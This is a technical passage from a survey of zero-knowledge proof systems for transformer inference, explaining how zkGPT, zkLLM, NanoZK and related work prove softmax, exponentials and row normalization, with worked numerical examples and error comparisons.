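The number of rows in the table is the range of the gaps multiplied by their scale. With outputs at a scale of 65,536, the exponential for any gap above 11.8 rounds to zero, so a range of 16 is more than enough. With the range fixed, the table's length depends only on the precision of the scores.

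| Scale of the scores | Largest error from rounding a score | Rows for gaps up to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ | 0.2% | 4,096 |
| 2¹² | 0.012% | 65,536 |
| 2¹⁶ | 0.0008% | 1,048,576 |
| 2²⁰ | 0.00005% | 16,777,216 |

Each extra bit of precision halves the error and doubles the table. zkGPT stores its values in 16 bits, which limits the table to about 65,536 rows. For a text of 32 tokens, GPT-2 computes 76,032 scores across its 12 layers of 12 heads each, so the table is about as long as the list of lookups. The prover's work in Lasso grows with the sum of the two lengths for a table like this. That is acceptable here, but four more bits of precision would require about a million rows for the same 76,032 lookups.

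A table can be shorter if the circuit calculates the values between its rows. According to an appendix of *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), the implementation's exponential table has 1,024 rows, evenly spaced between −8 and 0, and the circuit interpolates linearly between neighboring rows. Elsewhere, the paper describes 16-bit tables with 65,536 entries for softmax, normalization and activation functions, and gives the exponential a range from −8 to 8. The appendix corrects this description, explaining that a table of 65,536 rows would take up too much of the circuit and that "16-bit" refers only to the outputs.

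In the example, the gap of 369/256 lies exactly halfway between two of Wang's rows, whose values at a scale of 65,536 are 15,566 and 15,445. Linear interpolation gives their average, 15,505.5, which is within a tenth of a unit of the exact result. For this function, interpolating between points a distance Δ apart is off by at most Δ²/8, which is less than 0.000008 when Δ = 1/128. Wang gives a larger bound, 0.000025. The interpolation adds one multiplication and one addition to each lookup.

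NanoZK's exponential table has 1/64 as many entries as each of zkLLM's tables, which Sun and colleagues report have 65,536 entries each. Wang, however, lists zkLLM's tables as 8-bit and concludes that NanoZK's have 256 times as many entries.

The treatment of low scores is a more serious weakness. Wang replaces every gap above 8 with 8, so no token's exponential falls below exp(−8), or 0.000335. This hardly matters for one token, but the small amounts add up in a long text. Suppose one token has the highest score and the other 4,095 have scores so low that their exact attention weights are practically zero. Their clipped exponentials total 1.37, compared with 1 for the highest score, so they receive 58% of the attention. In a text of 128 tokens, the length Wang used to measure accuracy, such tokens would receive at most about 4%. The accuracy results therefore don't carry over to long texts.

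### Repeated squaring

The exponential is also the limit of a power: as N grows, (1 + x/N)^N approaches exp(x). If N is 2ⁿ, the circuit needs only n squarings, because squaring a number n times raises it to the power 2ⁿ. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *zkVC*, use this formula to prove transformers that classify images and sentences. They subtract the row maximum, which they check with the same two conditions as Hao and colleagues, and compute

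exp(x) ≈ (1 + x/2ⁿ)^(2ⁿ) for x between T and 0, and exp(x) ≈ 0 for x below T.

The circuit checks whether x is below the threshold T by decomposing numbers into bits. The formula is the limit above with a fixed N, although Zhang and colleagues call it a Taylor series. They give no values for n or T, both of which affect the accuracy.

For the example gap, three squarings give 13,374 instead of 15,505, which is 14% too low. Eight squarings give 15,442, only 0.4% too low. In general, the result is roughly the true value times exp(−x²/2ⁿ⁺¹), so the relative error grows with the square of the gap. With eight squarings, the result for a gap of 8 is 12% too low.

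The formula fails when x is below −2ⁿ. With n = 3, the base 1 + x/8 is zero at x = −8 and negative below that. Its eighth power is still positive, so the result rises again as x falls, reaching 1 at x = −16 and about 26 at x = −20. Without clipping, a token with a very low score would get most of the attention, so T must be no lower than −2ⁿ.

T can't be too close to zero either. Setting the exponential to zero for inputs below T avoids the leftover weight in NanoZK, but it can remove weight that those tokens should have. Each token loses up to exp(T), so a row of 4,096 tokens can lose up to 4,096 × exp(T). To keep that total below 1% of the highest score's exponential, T has to be about −13.

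Fixed-point arithmetic also limits n. Every squaring doubles the number of bits after the point. Starting from 16 bits, the eighth power needs 128 and the sixteenth needs 256, which is too many for the usual 254- or 255-bit field. Zhang and colleagues describe no rounding between squarings. Without rounding, a 16-bit base allows only three squarings, which leaves an error of 14% even at a moderate gap.

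A circuit that rounds after each squaring can do more squarings, but it has to prove every rounding. The power also magnifies any error in the base about 2ⁿ times, so more squarings help only if the scale grows too. For example, at a scale of 65,536 with n = 16, the number 1 + x/65,536 becomes the integer 65,536 + x, so x has to be a whole number. The example gap of 1.44 is therefore rounded to 1, which gives a result close to 0.37 instead of 0.24.

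Zhang and colleagues report no results with exact softmax, so their experiments don't measure how much accuracy the approximation loses. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, their model with approximated softmax throughout classified 81.0% of images correctly, and its proof took 10,700 seconds with Groth16, a widely used proof system. Their preferred model, which replaces softmax with simpler operations in some layers, classified 80.3% correctly, and its proof took 3,457 seconds.

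An ordinary polynomial of fixed degree also works poorly over wide ranges. Wang fitted degree-7 polynomials over the same ranges as NanoZK's tables, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, more than doubled. The fit was deliberately simple, and polynomials designed together with the model do much better.

### Splitting the gap into digits

zkLLM uses a property of the exponential that lets small tables replace a large one: the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. In base 32, the gap 369 has the digits 11 and 17, since 11 · 32 + 17 = 369. Therefore

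exp(−369/256) = exp(−352/256) · exp(−17/256).

One table can list the first factor for every possible high digit, and another can list the second factor for every possible low digit. If both tables have a scale of 256, their entries for this gap are

256 · exp(−352/256) = 64.73, which rounds to 65, and
256 · exp(−17/256) = 239.55, which rounds to 240.

The result, 65 · 240 = 15,600, already has the right scale because 256 · 256 = 65,536, so the circuit doesn't have to rescale it. The two tables cover all gaps from 0 to 1,023 with 64 rows in total, whereas a single table would need 1,024.

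Multiplying two table entries is less accurate than looking up the result in a single table. The exact result here is about 15,505, and the product is 0.6% too high, whereas a single table would be off by less than one unit. Both entries were rounded up, by 0.4% and 0.2%, and the multiplication combined the two errors. Rounding also prevents Lasso from simply splitting zkGPT's exponential table into two, since the product of two rounded values usually isn't the rounded value of the exact product. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the proved exponential as the product itself, and they accept the additional error.

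In general, zkLLM writes a gap x with K digits as

x = Σ xₖBₖ.

Here xₖ is a digit and Bₖ its place value, which is 1 for the lowest digit and 32 for the next one in the example. Each digit can have its own base. With s for the scale of the scores, the same step as before gives

exp(−x/s) = exp(−Σ xₖBₖ/s) = Π exp(−xₖBₖ/s).

The output also needs a scale, θ. Sun and colleagues write θ as a product of K smaller scales θₖ, one for each table. Multiplying both sides by θ then gives

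θ · exp(−x/s) = Π θₖ · exp(−xₖBₖ/s).

Table k lists every digit j from 0 up to the base minus 1, together with θₖ · exp(−j · Bₖ/s), rounded to an integer. The number s can include the factor √d from the attention formula, so the tables take care of that division too. For each score, the prover supplies the digits xₖ, the factors yₖ and the result y, and proves three conditions:

1. The digits represent the gap: x = Σ xₖBₖ.
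2. Every pair (xₖ, yₖ) is a row of table k.
3. The factors multiply to the result: y = Π yₖ.

The first condition is a sum and the third is a product, so only the second needs lookups. The first two together also prove that the gap is in range. A negative gap can't be a sum of nonnegative digits times their place values, so the proof fails if the shift is smaller than the highest score. This assumes that the largest number the digits can represent is far below p. Otherwise a gap could have a second set of digits whose sum wraps around p, as in the bit decompositions of the previous section.

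The output scale can be split unevenly between the tables. If the table for the high digit has a scale of 1,024 and the one for the low digit has 64, the entries for the example become 259 and 60, whose product is 15,540. The error falls from 95 to 35, although the output scale is still 65,536. A larger scale helps the high digit's table because its factors can be small, and rounding changes a small number by a larger percentage. Sun and colleagues use their error bound to choose the scales.

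### The highest and lowest digits

With more digits, each table gets a smaller part of the output scale. If that scale is 65,536 and is shared equally, two tables get 256 each, but four get only 16 each. At a scale of 16, rounding can change even a factor close to 1 by 3%. Sun and colleagues therefore look for digits whose tables don't need a share of the scale.

The circuit can leave a low digit's factor out of the product if the digit can reduce the exponential by only a few thousandths of a percent, because the factor is then practically 1 for every value of the digit. Its scale θₖ becomes 1, which leaves the whole output scale for the other tables. The digit still needs a lookup to prove that it is between 0 and its base minus 1. Without that check, a dishonest prover could put most of a large gap into the lowest digit, where it has no effect, and raise the token's attention weight.

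The tables for the highest digits only have to distinguish zero from nonzero. In the example, a third digit in base 32 would count multiples of 1,024, which represents 4 at a scale of 256. The exponential of −4 is about 1,200 at the output scale, so that digit still needs an ordinary table. A fourth digit would count multiples of 32,768, which represents 128, and the exponential of −128 rounds to zero at any practical scale. Its factor is therefore 1 if the digit is zero and 0 otherwise, and a factor of 0 makes the entire product zero. These factors are exact integers, so the table also works with a scale of 1.

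zkLLM needs many digits because it doesn't rescale the scores before softmax. The embeddings and weights have a scale of 2¹⁶. Multiplying them gives queries and keys with a scale of 2³², and multiplying those gives scores with a scale of 2⁶⁴. Sun and colleagues use K = 5 tables with 2¹⁶ entries each, so a gap can have up to 80 bits. A single table would need 2⁸⁰ rows, more than 10²⁴, while the five tables have 327,680 rows in total. Decomposing each gap into bits would take 80 secret values instead of five digits.

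The three lowest of the five digits each have a constant factor of 1. Together they hold 48 bits, so at a scale of 2⁶⁴ they add less than 1/65,536 to the exponent, and ignoring them changes the exponential by less than 0.002%. The fourth digit represents the rest of the fractional part, and the fifth represents the whole-number part, up to 65,535.

With these settings, the fifth digit needs a real exponential table, not just a test for zero. It counts units of QKᵀ before the division by √d. In a model with d = 128, one unit lowers the score by only 0.09 and the exponential by about 8%, so setting the result to zero would be badly wrong. Almost all of the table's 65,536 entries are zero, because the exponential becomes negligible after a few hundred rows.

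The same method also works for some activation functions. The sigmoid function, exp(z)/(exp(z) + 1), is the first entry of the softmax of the pair (z, 0). Sun and colleagues use this to prove SwiGLU, an activation function common in recent models, and approximate GELU as z · sigmoid(1.702z).

### How tlookup proves the lookups

For a text of 2,048 tokens, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has about 6.7 billion entries in its QKᵀ matrices, and zkLLM looks up five digits for each. Sun and colleagues designed their own lookup argument for this, called tlookup. It rests on an identity between sums of fractions. Let S₁, …, S_D be the secret list and T₁, …, T_N the public table. Every entry of the list occurs in the table exactly when there are numbers m₁, …, m_N such that

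Σ 1/(X + Sᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(X + Tⱼ)

for every X at which both sides are defined. An honest prover sets mⱼ to the number of times that Tⱼ occurs in the list.

Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the secret list is 2, 1, 2. The left side is 1/(X + 2) + 1/(X + 1) + 1/(X + 2). Collecting equal terms gives 1/(X + 1) + 2/(X + 2), so the multiplicities are 0, 1, 2 and 0. If the list is 5, 1, 2 instead, the left side contains 1/(X + 5), whose denominator is zero at X = −5. No denominator on the right is zero there, so no multiplicities can make the two sides equal.

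In a finite field, the list has to be shorter than the prime p, because multiplicities are also reduced modulo p. Modulo 13, thirteen copies of the illegal value 5 would contribute 13/(X + 5), which is zero, so the check would miss them. zkLLM's prime is about 2²⁵⁴, so no practical list is long enough to cause this problem.

The verifier compares the two sides at one random point β rather than for every X. The prover must commit to the list and the multiplicities before learning β, because otherwise it could choose multiplicities that make the two sides equal at that point even if the list is false. For example, for the false list 5, 1, 2, the left side at X = 1 is 1/6 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1, and the multiplicities 1, 0, 0 and 0 make the right side 1 as well. At X = 2, the left side is 61/84 and the same multiplicities give 1/2, so the verifier would reject the list if β were 2.

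Multiplying both sides of a false identity by all the denominators gives an equation between two different polynomials of degree less than D + N, so it holds at fewer than D + N points. With 2,048 tokens, one head has 2²² scores and each table has 2¹⁶ rows, so the chance of picking one of these points from about 2²⁵⁴ field elements is negligible. An honest prover can also fail if β makes a denominator zero, but that is equally unlikely.

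The circuit can handle the fractions because an inverse in a field is exact and easy to check. The prover supplies Aᵢ = 1/(β + Sᵢ) and Bⱼ = 1/(β + Tⱼ) as advice, and the circuit verifies that Aᵢ · (β + Sᵢ) = 1, that Bⱼ · (β + Tⱼ) = 1, and that the sum of the Aᵢ equals the sum of the mⱼBⱼ. A single sumcheck proves all these equations.

### Looking up pairs

The identity applies to single numbers, but an exponential table consists of pairs, so the verifier picks another random number, α, and both parties fold each pair (x, y) into the single number x + αy. In the example's high-digit table, the row (11, 65) becomes 11 + 65α. The prover then shows that every folded pair from the secret list occurs in the folded table.

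Folding could make a false pair look like a true one. For example, the table's row for digit 10 is (10, 73). If α were 1/7, the false pair (11, 66) would fold to the same number as that row, because 11 + 66/7 = 10 + 73/7. But for any false pair and any row, at most one value of α makes the two fold to the same number. The prover has to commit to its digits and factors before the verifier picks α, so it can't choose them to fit α. zkLLM's commitments can be added and multiplied by known numbers, so the verifier computes the commitment to the folded list x + αy from the commitments to x and y, and the prover doesn't need to make a new one.

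### Why tlookup suits GPUs

A graphics processor (GPU) is fast when it can apply the same operation to many numbers independently. In tlookup, each Aᵢ depends only on β and one entry of the list, so the processor can calculate them all at once. The sumcheck then combines entries in pairs and halves the lists in each round, which also parallelizes well. The prover can count the multiplicities in time proportional to the length of the list.

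Sun and colleagues contrast this with earlier lookup arguments based on polynomials in one variable, whose computations they call intrinsically sequential. Plookup, which NanoZK uses, sorts the list and the table together and calculates a running product along the result, where each value depends on the one before. Sorting and running products can both be done in parallel, so "intrinsically" is too strong, but tlookup avoids both steps. It also keeps the data in the same matrix form as the model's own computations.

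The table's length must divide the length of the list. With 2,048 tokens, a head has 2²² scores, which is 64 times the table's 65,536 rows, so the requirement is met. With 128 tokens, a head has only 16,384 scores, so the prover has to pad the list or combine several heads.

### The exponential in zkLLMPoT

*zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) uses nearly the same construction. It splits each gap into digits with different bases, gives each digit its own table and scale, and multiplies the factors. For the lowest digits it checks only the range. The highest digit's table saturates, so a large gap gives zero. The lookups use the same identity between sums of fractions and the same folding of pairs. The implementation takes its GPU code for field and curve arithmetic from zkLLM.

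The two systems divide the gap differently. zkLLM leaves out the three lowest digits, so two factors remain. *zkLLMPoT* doesn't list its bases or scales, but it gives the degree of the product's sumcheck as 4. The degree is one more than the number of factors, so there must be three factors. An additional factor allows smaller tables, but it adds another rounded value to the product and raises the degree of the polynomials that the prover sends in each round.

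The higher degree hardly affects security. *zkLLMPoT* combines all heads of a layer in one argument. For a text of 512 tokens and OPT-1.3B, a language model with 32 heads per layer, this gives 2²³ scores and 23 rounds of sumcheck. A false product passes with a probability of at most 92 (4 · 23) divided by the field size, which is less than 2⁻²⁴⁸. Folding pairs has a higher but still negligible error, below 2⁻²²⁰ for the largest lookup, which checks 2²³ values against a table of 4,096 rows.

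In *zkLLMPoT*, the verifier computes the public tables itself instead of accepting the prover's claims about them. A prover who chose the exponential table could control how the model distributes its attention, and every lookup would still succeed. To prevent this, zkLLM commits to its tables during setup without the secret randomness that hides the weights, so anyone can recompute the commitments and compare them.

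## How is a row of softmax made to sum to one?

An exponential table handles one score at a time, but the attention weights in a row must add up to one. zkGPT uses the usual method and divides each exponential by the sum of the exponentials in its row. zkLLM instead picks a shift that makes the exponentials add up to one, so the circuit only has to check the sum.

Both systems can process the example row. At a scale of 256, its scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 become 512, 256, 0 and −256. The four attention weights use a scale of 65,536, so they should sum to 65,536.

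### Dividing by the sum

Qu and colleagues follow the ordinary softmax formula. For each row, the prover supplies the largest score, M, and subtracts each score from M to get its gap. It then looks up exp(−gap) for each gap (the printed formula omits the minus sign) and adds the results. Finally, it divides each exponential by the sum, rounds the quotient, and proves the rounding with two inequalities. In the example, M is 512 and the exponentials sum to 398.

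| Score | Gap | Exponential | Attention weight | Range-checked differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0 | 256 | 42,154 | 246 and 549 |
| 256 | 256 | 94 | 15,478 | 678 and 117 |
| 0 | 512 | 35 | 5,763 | 570 and 225 |
| −256 | 768 | 13 | 2,141 | 98 and 697 |

The last column shows how far each side of the division's double inequality is from failing.

The four attention weights add up to exactly 65,536, partly by luck. With three equal scores, each weight would be 21,845.33, which rounds to 21,845, for a total of 65,535. zkGPT doesn't check the total and doesn't need to, because every weight is within half a unit of the exact quotient. The total for a row of 2,048 tokens can therefore be off by at most 1,024 units, or 1.6%, and it gets close to that only if nearly all the weights are rounded in the same direction.

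### A maximum that is too large

Dividing by the sum cancels a wrong shift only if the exponentials are exact. Suppose the prover claims M is 1,536, which is 1,024 too large. The gaps become 1,024, 1,280, 1,536 and 1,792, and the table returns 5, 2, 1 and 0. These sum to 8, so the attention weights are 40,960, 16,384, 8,192 and 0.

Every lookup and division in this row is correct, and the weights still add up to 65,536. But the third token's weight has risen by 42%, and the fourth token's has fallen to zero. At a scale of 256, a shift of 1,024 represents 4, so it divides every exponential by e⁴, or about 55. The largest exponential falls from 256 to 4.7, so every exponential in the row has to be represented by an integer from 0 to 5.

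A finer table makes honest mistakes less harmful. At a scale of 65,536, the same shift gives exponentials of 1,200, 442, 162 and 60, and all four attention weights are within half a percent of the correct ones. But a dishonest prover can still claim an even larger maximum, so the circuit has to prove that M is exactly the row maximum, with the two conditions that Hao and colleagues use.

### Postponing the division

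zkGPT's optimized version never computes the attention weights. The next step in attention multiplies them by V, and all the weights in a row have the same denominator. The circuit can therefore multiply first and divide afterwards:

output = (e₁v₁ + … + eₙvₙ) / (e₁ + … + eₙ).

Here e₁, …, eₙ are the exponentials of the row and v₁, …, vₙ are the entries in one column of V. If the four tokens in the example have the values 10, 20, 30 and 40, the numerator is 2,560 + 1,880 + 1,050 + 520 = 6,010. Dividing by 398 gives 15.10, so the prover supplies 15. The circuit checks that 398 · 29 = 11,542 is at most 2 · 6,010 = 12,020, and that 12,020 is at most 398 · 31 − 1 = 12,337.

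In this version, the weights are the unrounded fractions 256/398, 94/398, 35/398 and 13/398, which add up to exactly one. After the exponentials, the circuit rounds only the output, which it has to rescale anyway.

This is an example of the constraint fusion described earlier. Qu and colleagues also merge the rescaling of QKᵀ with the division by √d, both of which come before the softmax. Together, the two mergers reduce the roundings per score from three to one. Each output number still needs one rounding. With 32 tokens, a layer of GPT-2 has 6,336 scores and 24,576 output numbers, so the total number of roundings falls from 43,584 to 30,912.

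NanoZK replaces the divisions with one reciprocal per row. It looks up 1/S, where S is the sum of the exponentials, and multiplies each exponential by it. In the example, S is 398/256, and its reciprocal at a scale of 65,536 is 42,154. Multiplying the exponentials by 42,154 and rescaling gives the same four attention weights as zkGPT. Each product still has to be rounded, but the divisor is now a fixed power of two, so the remainder must lie in a fixed interval, and the circuit can check this with one range check instead of two.

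This method is less accurate for long rows, because the reciprocal of a long row's sum is small and rounding changes a small number by a larger percentage. For a sum of 1,500, the reciprocal at this scale is 43.7, which rounds to 44 and makes every weight in the row 0.7% too large. NanoZK's circuit for the maximum takes at most 256 scores, and for rows of that length the error would stay below 0.2%.

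Solberg keeps the reciprocal accurate for long rows as well. Sable multiplies or divides the sum by a power of two so that it lies between 32,768 and 65,535. At a scale of 1,024, the exponentials of the example row add up to 1,591, and multiplying by 32 gives 50,912. The circuit looks up the reciprocal of this number and accounts for the power of two in the final rounding. The method covers sums from 2¹⁰ to 2³⁰ with a table of only 32,768 reciprocals. Like zkGPT after fusion, Sable multiplies by V before it normalizes.

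### Choosing a shift that makes the sum one

Sun and colleagues avoid both the maximum and the division. With a shift c, the exponentials of a row add up to

exp(z₁ − c) + … + exp(zₙ − c) = exp(−c) · (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

The shifted exponentials exp(zᵢ − c) sum to one only if c is the logarithm of the sum of the unshifted exponentials. Each shifted exponential is then exp(zᵢ) divided by that sum, which is the softmax formula. So if the circuit checks that the whole row uses the same shift and that the shifted exponentials sum to one, it has also checked that they are the attention weights.

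In zkLLM, the scores are entries of QKᵀ with a scale of γ, before the division by √d. The shift therefore has the form

ẑ = γ√d · ln(Σ exp(zⱼ/(γ√d))).

The example scores already include the division by √d, so the factor in front of the logarithm is 256. The sum of the unshifted exponentials is 11.4752, and 256 · ln(11.4752) = 624.69, which rounds to 625. The prover computes this outside the circuit with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so the circuit never evaluates the logarithm.

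With a shift of 625, the gaps are 113, 369, 625 and 881. The circuit splits each gap into two digits in base 32, looks up a factor for each digit, and multiplies the factors.

| Score | Gap | Digits | Factors | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 113 | 3 and 17 | 176 · 240 | 42,240 |
| 256 | 369 | 11 and 17 | 65 · 240 | 15,600 |
| 0 | 625 | 19 and 17 | 24 · 240 | 5,760 |
| −256 | 881 | 27 and 17 | 9 · 240 | 2,160 |

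These attention weights add up to 65,760, which is 224 too high. Two roundings cause the difference. Rounding the shift up to 625 makes every exponential slightly smaller, so the weights would add up to 65,456, or 80 too low, if the exponentials were then computed exactly. But all the factors in this row happen to round up, which adds 304.

No integer shift gives a total of exactly 65,536. A shift of 624 produces the same four weights, because its lowest digit, 16, also has a rounded factor of 240. A shift of 626 gives a total of 65,486. If the circuit required an exact sum, an honest prover could not prove this row.

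The circuit therefore accepts any sum in an interval around 65,536. With a tolerance of 1%, roughly the error that Sun and colleagues report for zkLLM, the allowed sums run from 64,881 to 66,191. A public table lists these 1,311 integers, and the prover shows with a lookup that the row's sum is among them. (The tolerance also admits several neighboring shifts, which gives a dishonest prover some freedom.)

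The check on the sum also constrains the shift, so a separate check on the maximum is unnecessary. If the prover made the shift 1,024 too large, as in the zkGPT example, the weights would add up to only about 1,200, and the lookup would fail. A shift that is much too small makes the sum too large, and a shift below the highest score produces a negative gap, which has no valid digits.

Proving the sum takes one lookup per row. For a text of 2,048 tokens, an attention head has 2,048 sums but about 4.2 million scores, so these lookups add almost nothing to the prover's work.

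### The zkAttn protocol

zkAttn, the part of zkLLM that proves attention, has three stages: setup, computation and proof.

The setup happens once, before any prompt arrives. The two parties agree on the range of the gaps, the base of each digit, the scales and the tolerance for the row sums. These choices determine a table of allowed values for each digit, a table of factors for each digit that affects the exponential, and a single table of allowed row sums. The setup produces a short commitment to each table.

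During the computation, the prover runs the attention step and commits to the results. For every score it commits to

- the score itself,
- its digits,
- the factors from the tables,
- the resulting attention weight.

For every row, the prover also commits to the shift and the sum, which are 625 and 65,760 in the example. The full system has five digits per score, and the three lowest digits have a constant factor of 1, so the prover commits to nine values per score: the score, five digits, two factors and the weight.

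The proof stage begins with the lookups. The prover uses tlookup to show that every digit is in its allowed range. It then uses the folding described earlier to show that each of the two highest digits has the right factor. A final lookup checks the row sums.

The remaining conditions involve only sums and products, so the prover can show them with sumcheck:

1. The digits represent the gap.
2. The gap is the row's shift minus the score.
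3. The attention weight is the product of the factors.
4. The row sum is the sum of the attention weights.

At the end of the sumcheck, the verifier needs the values of the committed matrices at a few random points. The prover supplies these values and proves that they match the commitments. The prover and verifier run separate sumchecks for the two matrix multiplications, QKᵀ before the softmax and the product with V after it.

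The argument depends on the second condition, that every score in a row uses the same shift. If each score could have its own shift, a dishonest prover could give the score −256 a gap of 113 and the score 512 a gap of 881, and swap the other two gaps as well. The attention weights would then be 2,160, 5,760, 15,600 and 42,240. Their sum would still be 65,760 and all the lookups would succeed, but the token with the lowest score would receive the most attention. zkAttn prevents this by committing to one shift per row and using it for every score in that row.

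The protocol as written also makes seven lookups per score when five would be enough. It first proves that all five digits are in range, then looks up two of them again together with their factors. The second lookup succeeds only for digits in the table, so the first is redundant for these two.

The length restriction in tlookup also applies to the list of allowed sums. The prover can pad the 1,311 allowed sums to 2,048 entries, the next power of two, by repeating some of them. The padded list is just short enough for a head with 2,048 rows, but too long for a shorter text, which gives fewer rows.

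### The same shift in fine-tuning

*VeriLoRA* applies this method to fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further for a particular task. It covers LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weight matrices and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to one of the original matrices. A proof of a training step has to cover running the model, computing the gradients that indicate how to change the thin matrices, and updating them.

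The paper works out the case in which training adjusts the matrices that produce V. The gradient for V contains the transposed matrix of attention weights that softmax produces, so an error in those weights affects the direction of training updates as well as the model's output.

For softmax, *VeriLoRA* uses the same logarithmic shift and splitting into digits as zkLLM, and in its experiments the same five tables of 65,536 entries. The prover must show that the digits represent the shifted score, that each factor comes from its table, and that the factors multiply to the attention weight. Unlike zkLLM's protocol, VeriLoRA's published protocol doesn't check that the row sums to one.

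Without that check, the prover can choose the shift. In the example, it could use 512 instead of 625. The gaps would then be 0, 256, 512 and 768, and the products of the table entries would be 65,536, 24,064, 8,960 and 3,328. All three conditions would hold, but the weights would add up to 155% of the correct total, making the attention head's output about 55% too large. With a very large shift, all the weights would round to zero, making the output zero. An implementation of this protocol needs zkLLM's row-sum lookup to prevent both errors.

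The printed tables also omit an output scale. Their entries are exp(−…) rounded down, so every entry would be 0 except the one for the digit zero, which would be 1. The implementation presumably includes a scale, as zkLLM does.

*VeriLoRA* also multiplies the factors in an odd way. It proves elementwise products with a lookup in a table of all possible input pairs and their products, which would need up to 2³² rows for two 16-bit factors. zkLLM proves the same products with sumcheck and no table.

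On one graphics processor, proving one training step on a single example took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. The paper doesn't give a separate time for softmax.

### Splitting a row into segments

The framework in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* divides by the sum, like zkGPT, but splits each row into small pieces and proves them separately, so no circuit contains a whole row. It then merges the proofs recursively, with each new proof certifying that earlier ones are valid. The resulting proof is the same size regardless of the size of the model. The paper applies the framework to the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 and calls the integer version ZK-DeepSeek.

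The circuit computes exponentials as powers of two. Since exp(x) equals 2 to the power of x · log₂(e), it multiplies each gap by log₂(e) and splits the result into a whole number and a fraction. It looks up the power of two for the fraction in a table. The whole number determines how many times the circuit halves the table entry, which it does by dropping binary digits.

For the third score in the example, the gap is 512. At a scale of 256, log₂(e) is 369, so the product is 512 · 369/256 = 738, or 2 · 256 + 226. The table entry for the fraction 226/256 is 139. Halving it twice gives 34.75, which rounds down to 34. The four exponentials are 256, 94, 34 and 12, compared with 256, 94, 35 and 13 in zkGPT. The last two are lower because this method always rounds down at the end.

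A table for fractions can be short because it only has to cover the interval from 0 to 1, no matter how far the scores are below the maximum. But the circuit also has to prove the halving, and the number of halvings differs from score to score.

Each new token a model generates makes the rows longer, but a circuit has a fixed size. The framework therefore splits each head's part of a row into segments of equal length (32 scores in the experiment). It pads the last segment with a large negative number, whose exponential is zero, so the padding doesn't change the sum.

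Each segment of the row has its own proof, which also records the sum of that segment's exponentials. If the example row were split into segments of two scores, the first sum would be 256 + 94 = 350 and the second would be 34 + 12 = 46. Merging the two proofs adds these sums to get 396. Another proof then wraps the merged one and checks the total.

The attention weights within a segment depend on that total, which includes scores from other segments. Presumably, each segment proof divides by a claimed total, and the wrapping proof compares the claim with the actual sum. The maximum, M, raises the same issue, because all segments must subtract the same M but only one needs to contain it. The paper subtracts the maximum "for numerical stability," but its description of the merged proofs mentions only the check on the sum. A sound implementation would also have to pass M from segment to segment,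 along with a record of whether any score equals it.

In the experiment, the framework proved the softmax of one attention layer with 128 heads for 24 tokens. Each row of a head had 24 scores and fit in one segment, a quarter of which was padding. The 3,072 segment proofs took about 9 seconds each, or 7.7 hours in total, and merging them brought the time to almost 11 hours (39,456 seconds). Proof generation ran on an ordinary processor without a GPU.

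### The work per score

zkLLM's way of normalizing a row seems as though it should need much less work than zkGPT's, since it has no divisions. Counting everything between the matrix product QKᵀ and the multiplication by V gives a different picture. The table counts what each protocol needs for one score, as published.

| | Range lookups | Exponential lookups | Values supplied by the prover |
|---|---|---|---|
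| zkGPT before fusion | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| zkGPT after fusion | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| zkLLM | 5 | 2 | 9 |

Before fusion, zkGPT rounds three times per score: when it rescales QKᵀ, when it divides by √d, and when it divides by the sum. Each rounding adds one supplied value and two range lookups. After fusion, only one of these roundings remains. (The counts leave out the rounding of each output number, the product that proves the maximum, and the extra range checks that some of the rounded values need.)

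zkLLM has more lookups partly because it doesn't rescale the scores before softmax. A circuit that rescaled them would drop the three lowest digits, but it would have to range-check the 48-bit remainder, which also takes three lookups in tables of 65,536 rows. In effect, zkLLM performs the rescaling and the exponential in the same step.

A lookup also takes a different amount of work in each system. Lasso splits each of zkGPT's range lookups into parts. With two parts each, the optimized zkGPT makes five lookups in small tables for each score. zkLLM makes seven, or five without the redundant ones.

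The lookup arguments also require commitments. Lasso adds about three field elements for each part of each lookup, and tlookup adds one inverse for each lookup. The total per score is about 43 elements for zkGPT before fusion, 17 after fusion, and 16 for zkLLM. These totals include the supplied values and the lookup commitments, but not the elements that depend only on the length of the tables. Avoiding the division therefore saves many commitments compared with the unoptimized zkGPT, but almost none once zkGPT postpones the division to the output.

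These totals count all field elements equally, although larger numbers take more work to commit to. zkLLM's digits have at most 16 bits, while the inverses in tlookup are spread over the entire 255-bit field. The systems also cover different sets of scores. Qu and colleagues define their constraints only for a token's scores with itself and earlier tokens, while Sun and colleagues define zkAttn for the full matrix, which has almost twice as many entries for a long text.

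## How far are the proved attention weights from the exact ones?

Even a prover that follows the protocol exactly gets slightly wrong attention weights, because the circuit rounds at several points. The L1 error measures how wrong a row of weights is by summing the absolute errors of its entries. If two rows of attention weights each sum to one, their L1 distance is at most 2, and it equals 2 only when they give weight to entirely different tokens.

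The table compares the two designs from the previous section on the example row. All weights are in units of 1/65,536.

| Score | Exact weight | Shift (zkLLM) | Error | Division (zkGPT) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42,199.6 | 42,240 | +40.4 | 42,154 | −45.6 |
| 1 | 15,524.4 | 15,600 | +75.6 | 15,478 | −46.4 |
| 0 | 5,711.1 | 5,760 | +48.9 | 5,763 | +51.9 |
| −1 | 2,101.0 | 2,160 | +59.0 | 2,141 | +40.0 |
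| L1 error | | | 224 | | 184 |

As fractions, the L1 errors are 0.0034 for the shift and 0.0028 for the division.

The scores in this row are whole numbers, so rounding them to a scale of 256 changes nothing, and the circuit drops no digits. The error therefore comes only from rounding the shift and the table entries, which change the row sum in opposite directions, as the previous section showed. Rounding the table entries has the larger effect in all four weights, so the L1 error equals the excess in the row sum, 224 units.

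In the division design, nearly all of the error comes from rounding the exponentials to 256, 94, 35 and 13. The L1 error is 183.5 units before the final rounding and 183.8 after it. A more precise exponential table would therefore reduce the error much more than more precise attention weights would. With table outputs at a scale of 65,536, this row's error would fall to about one unit.

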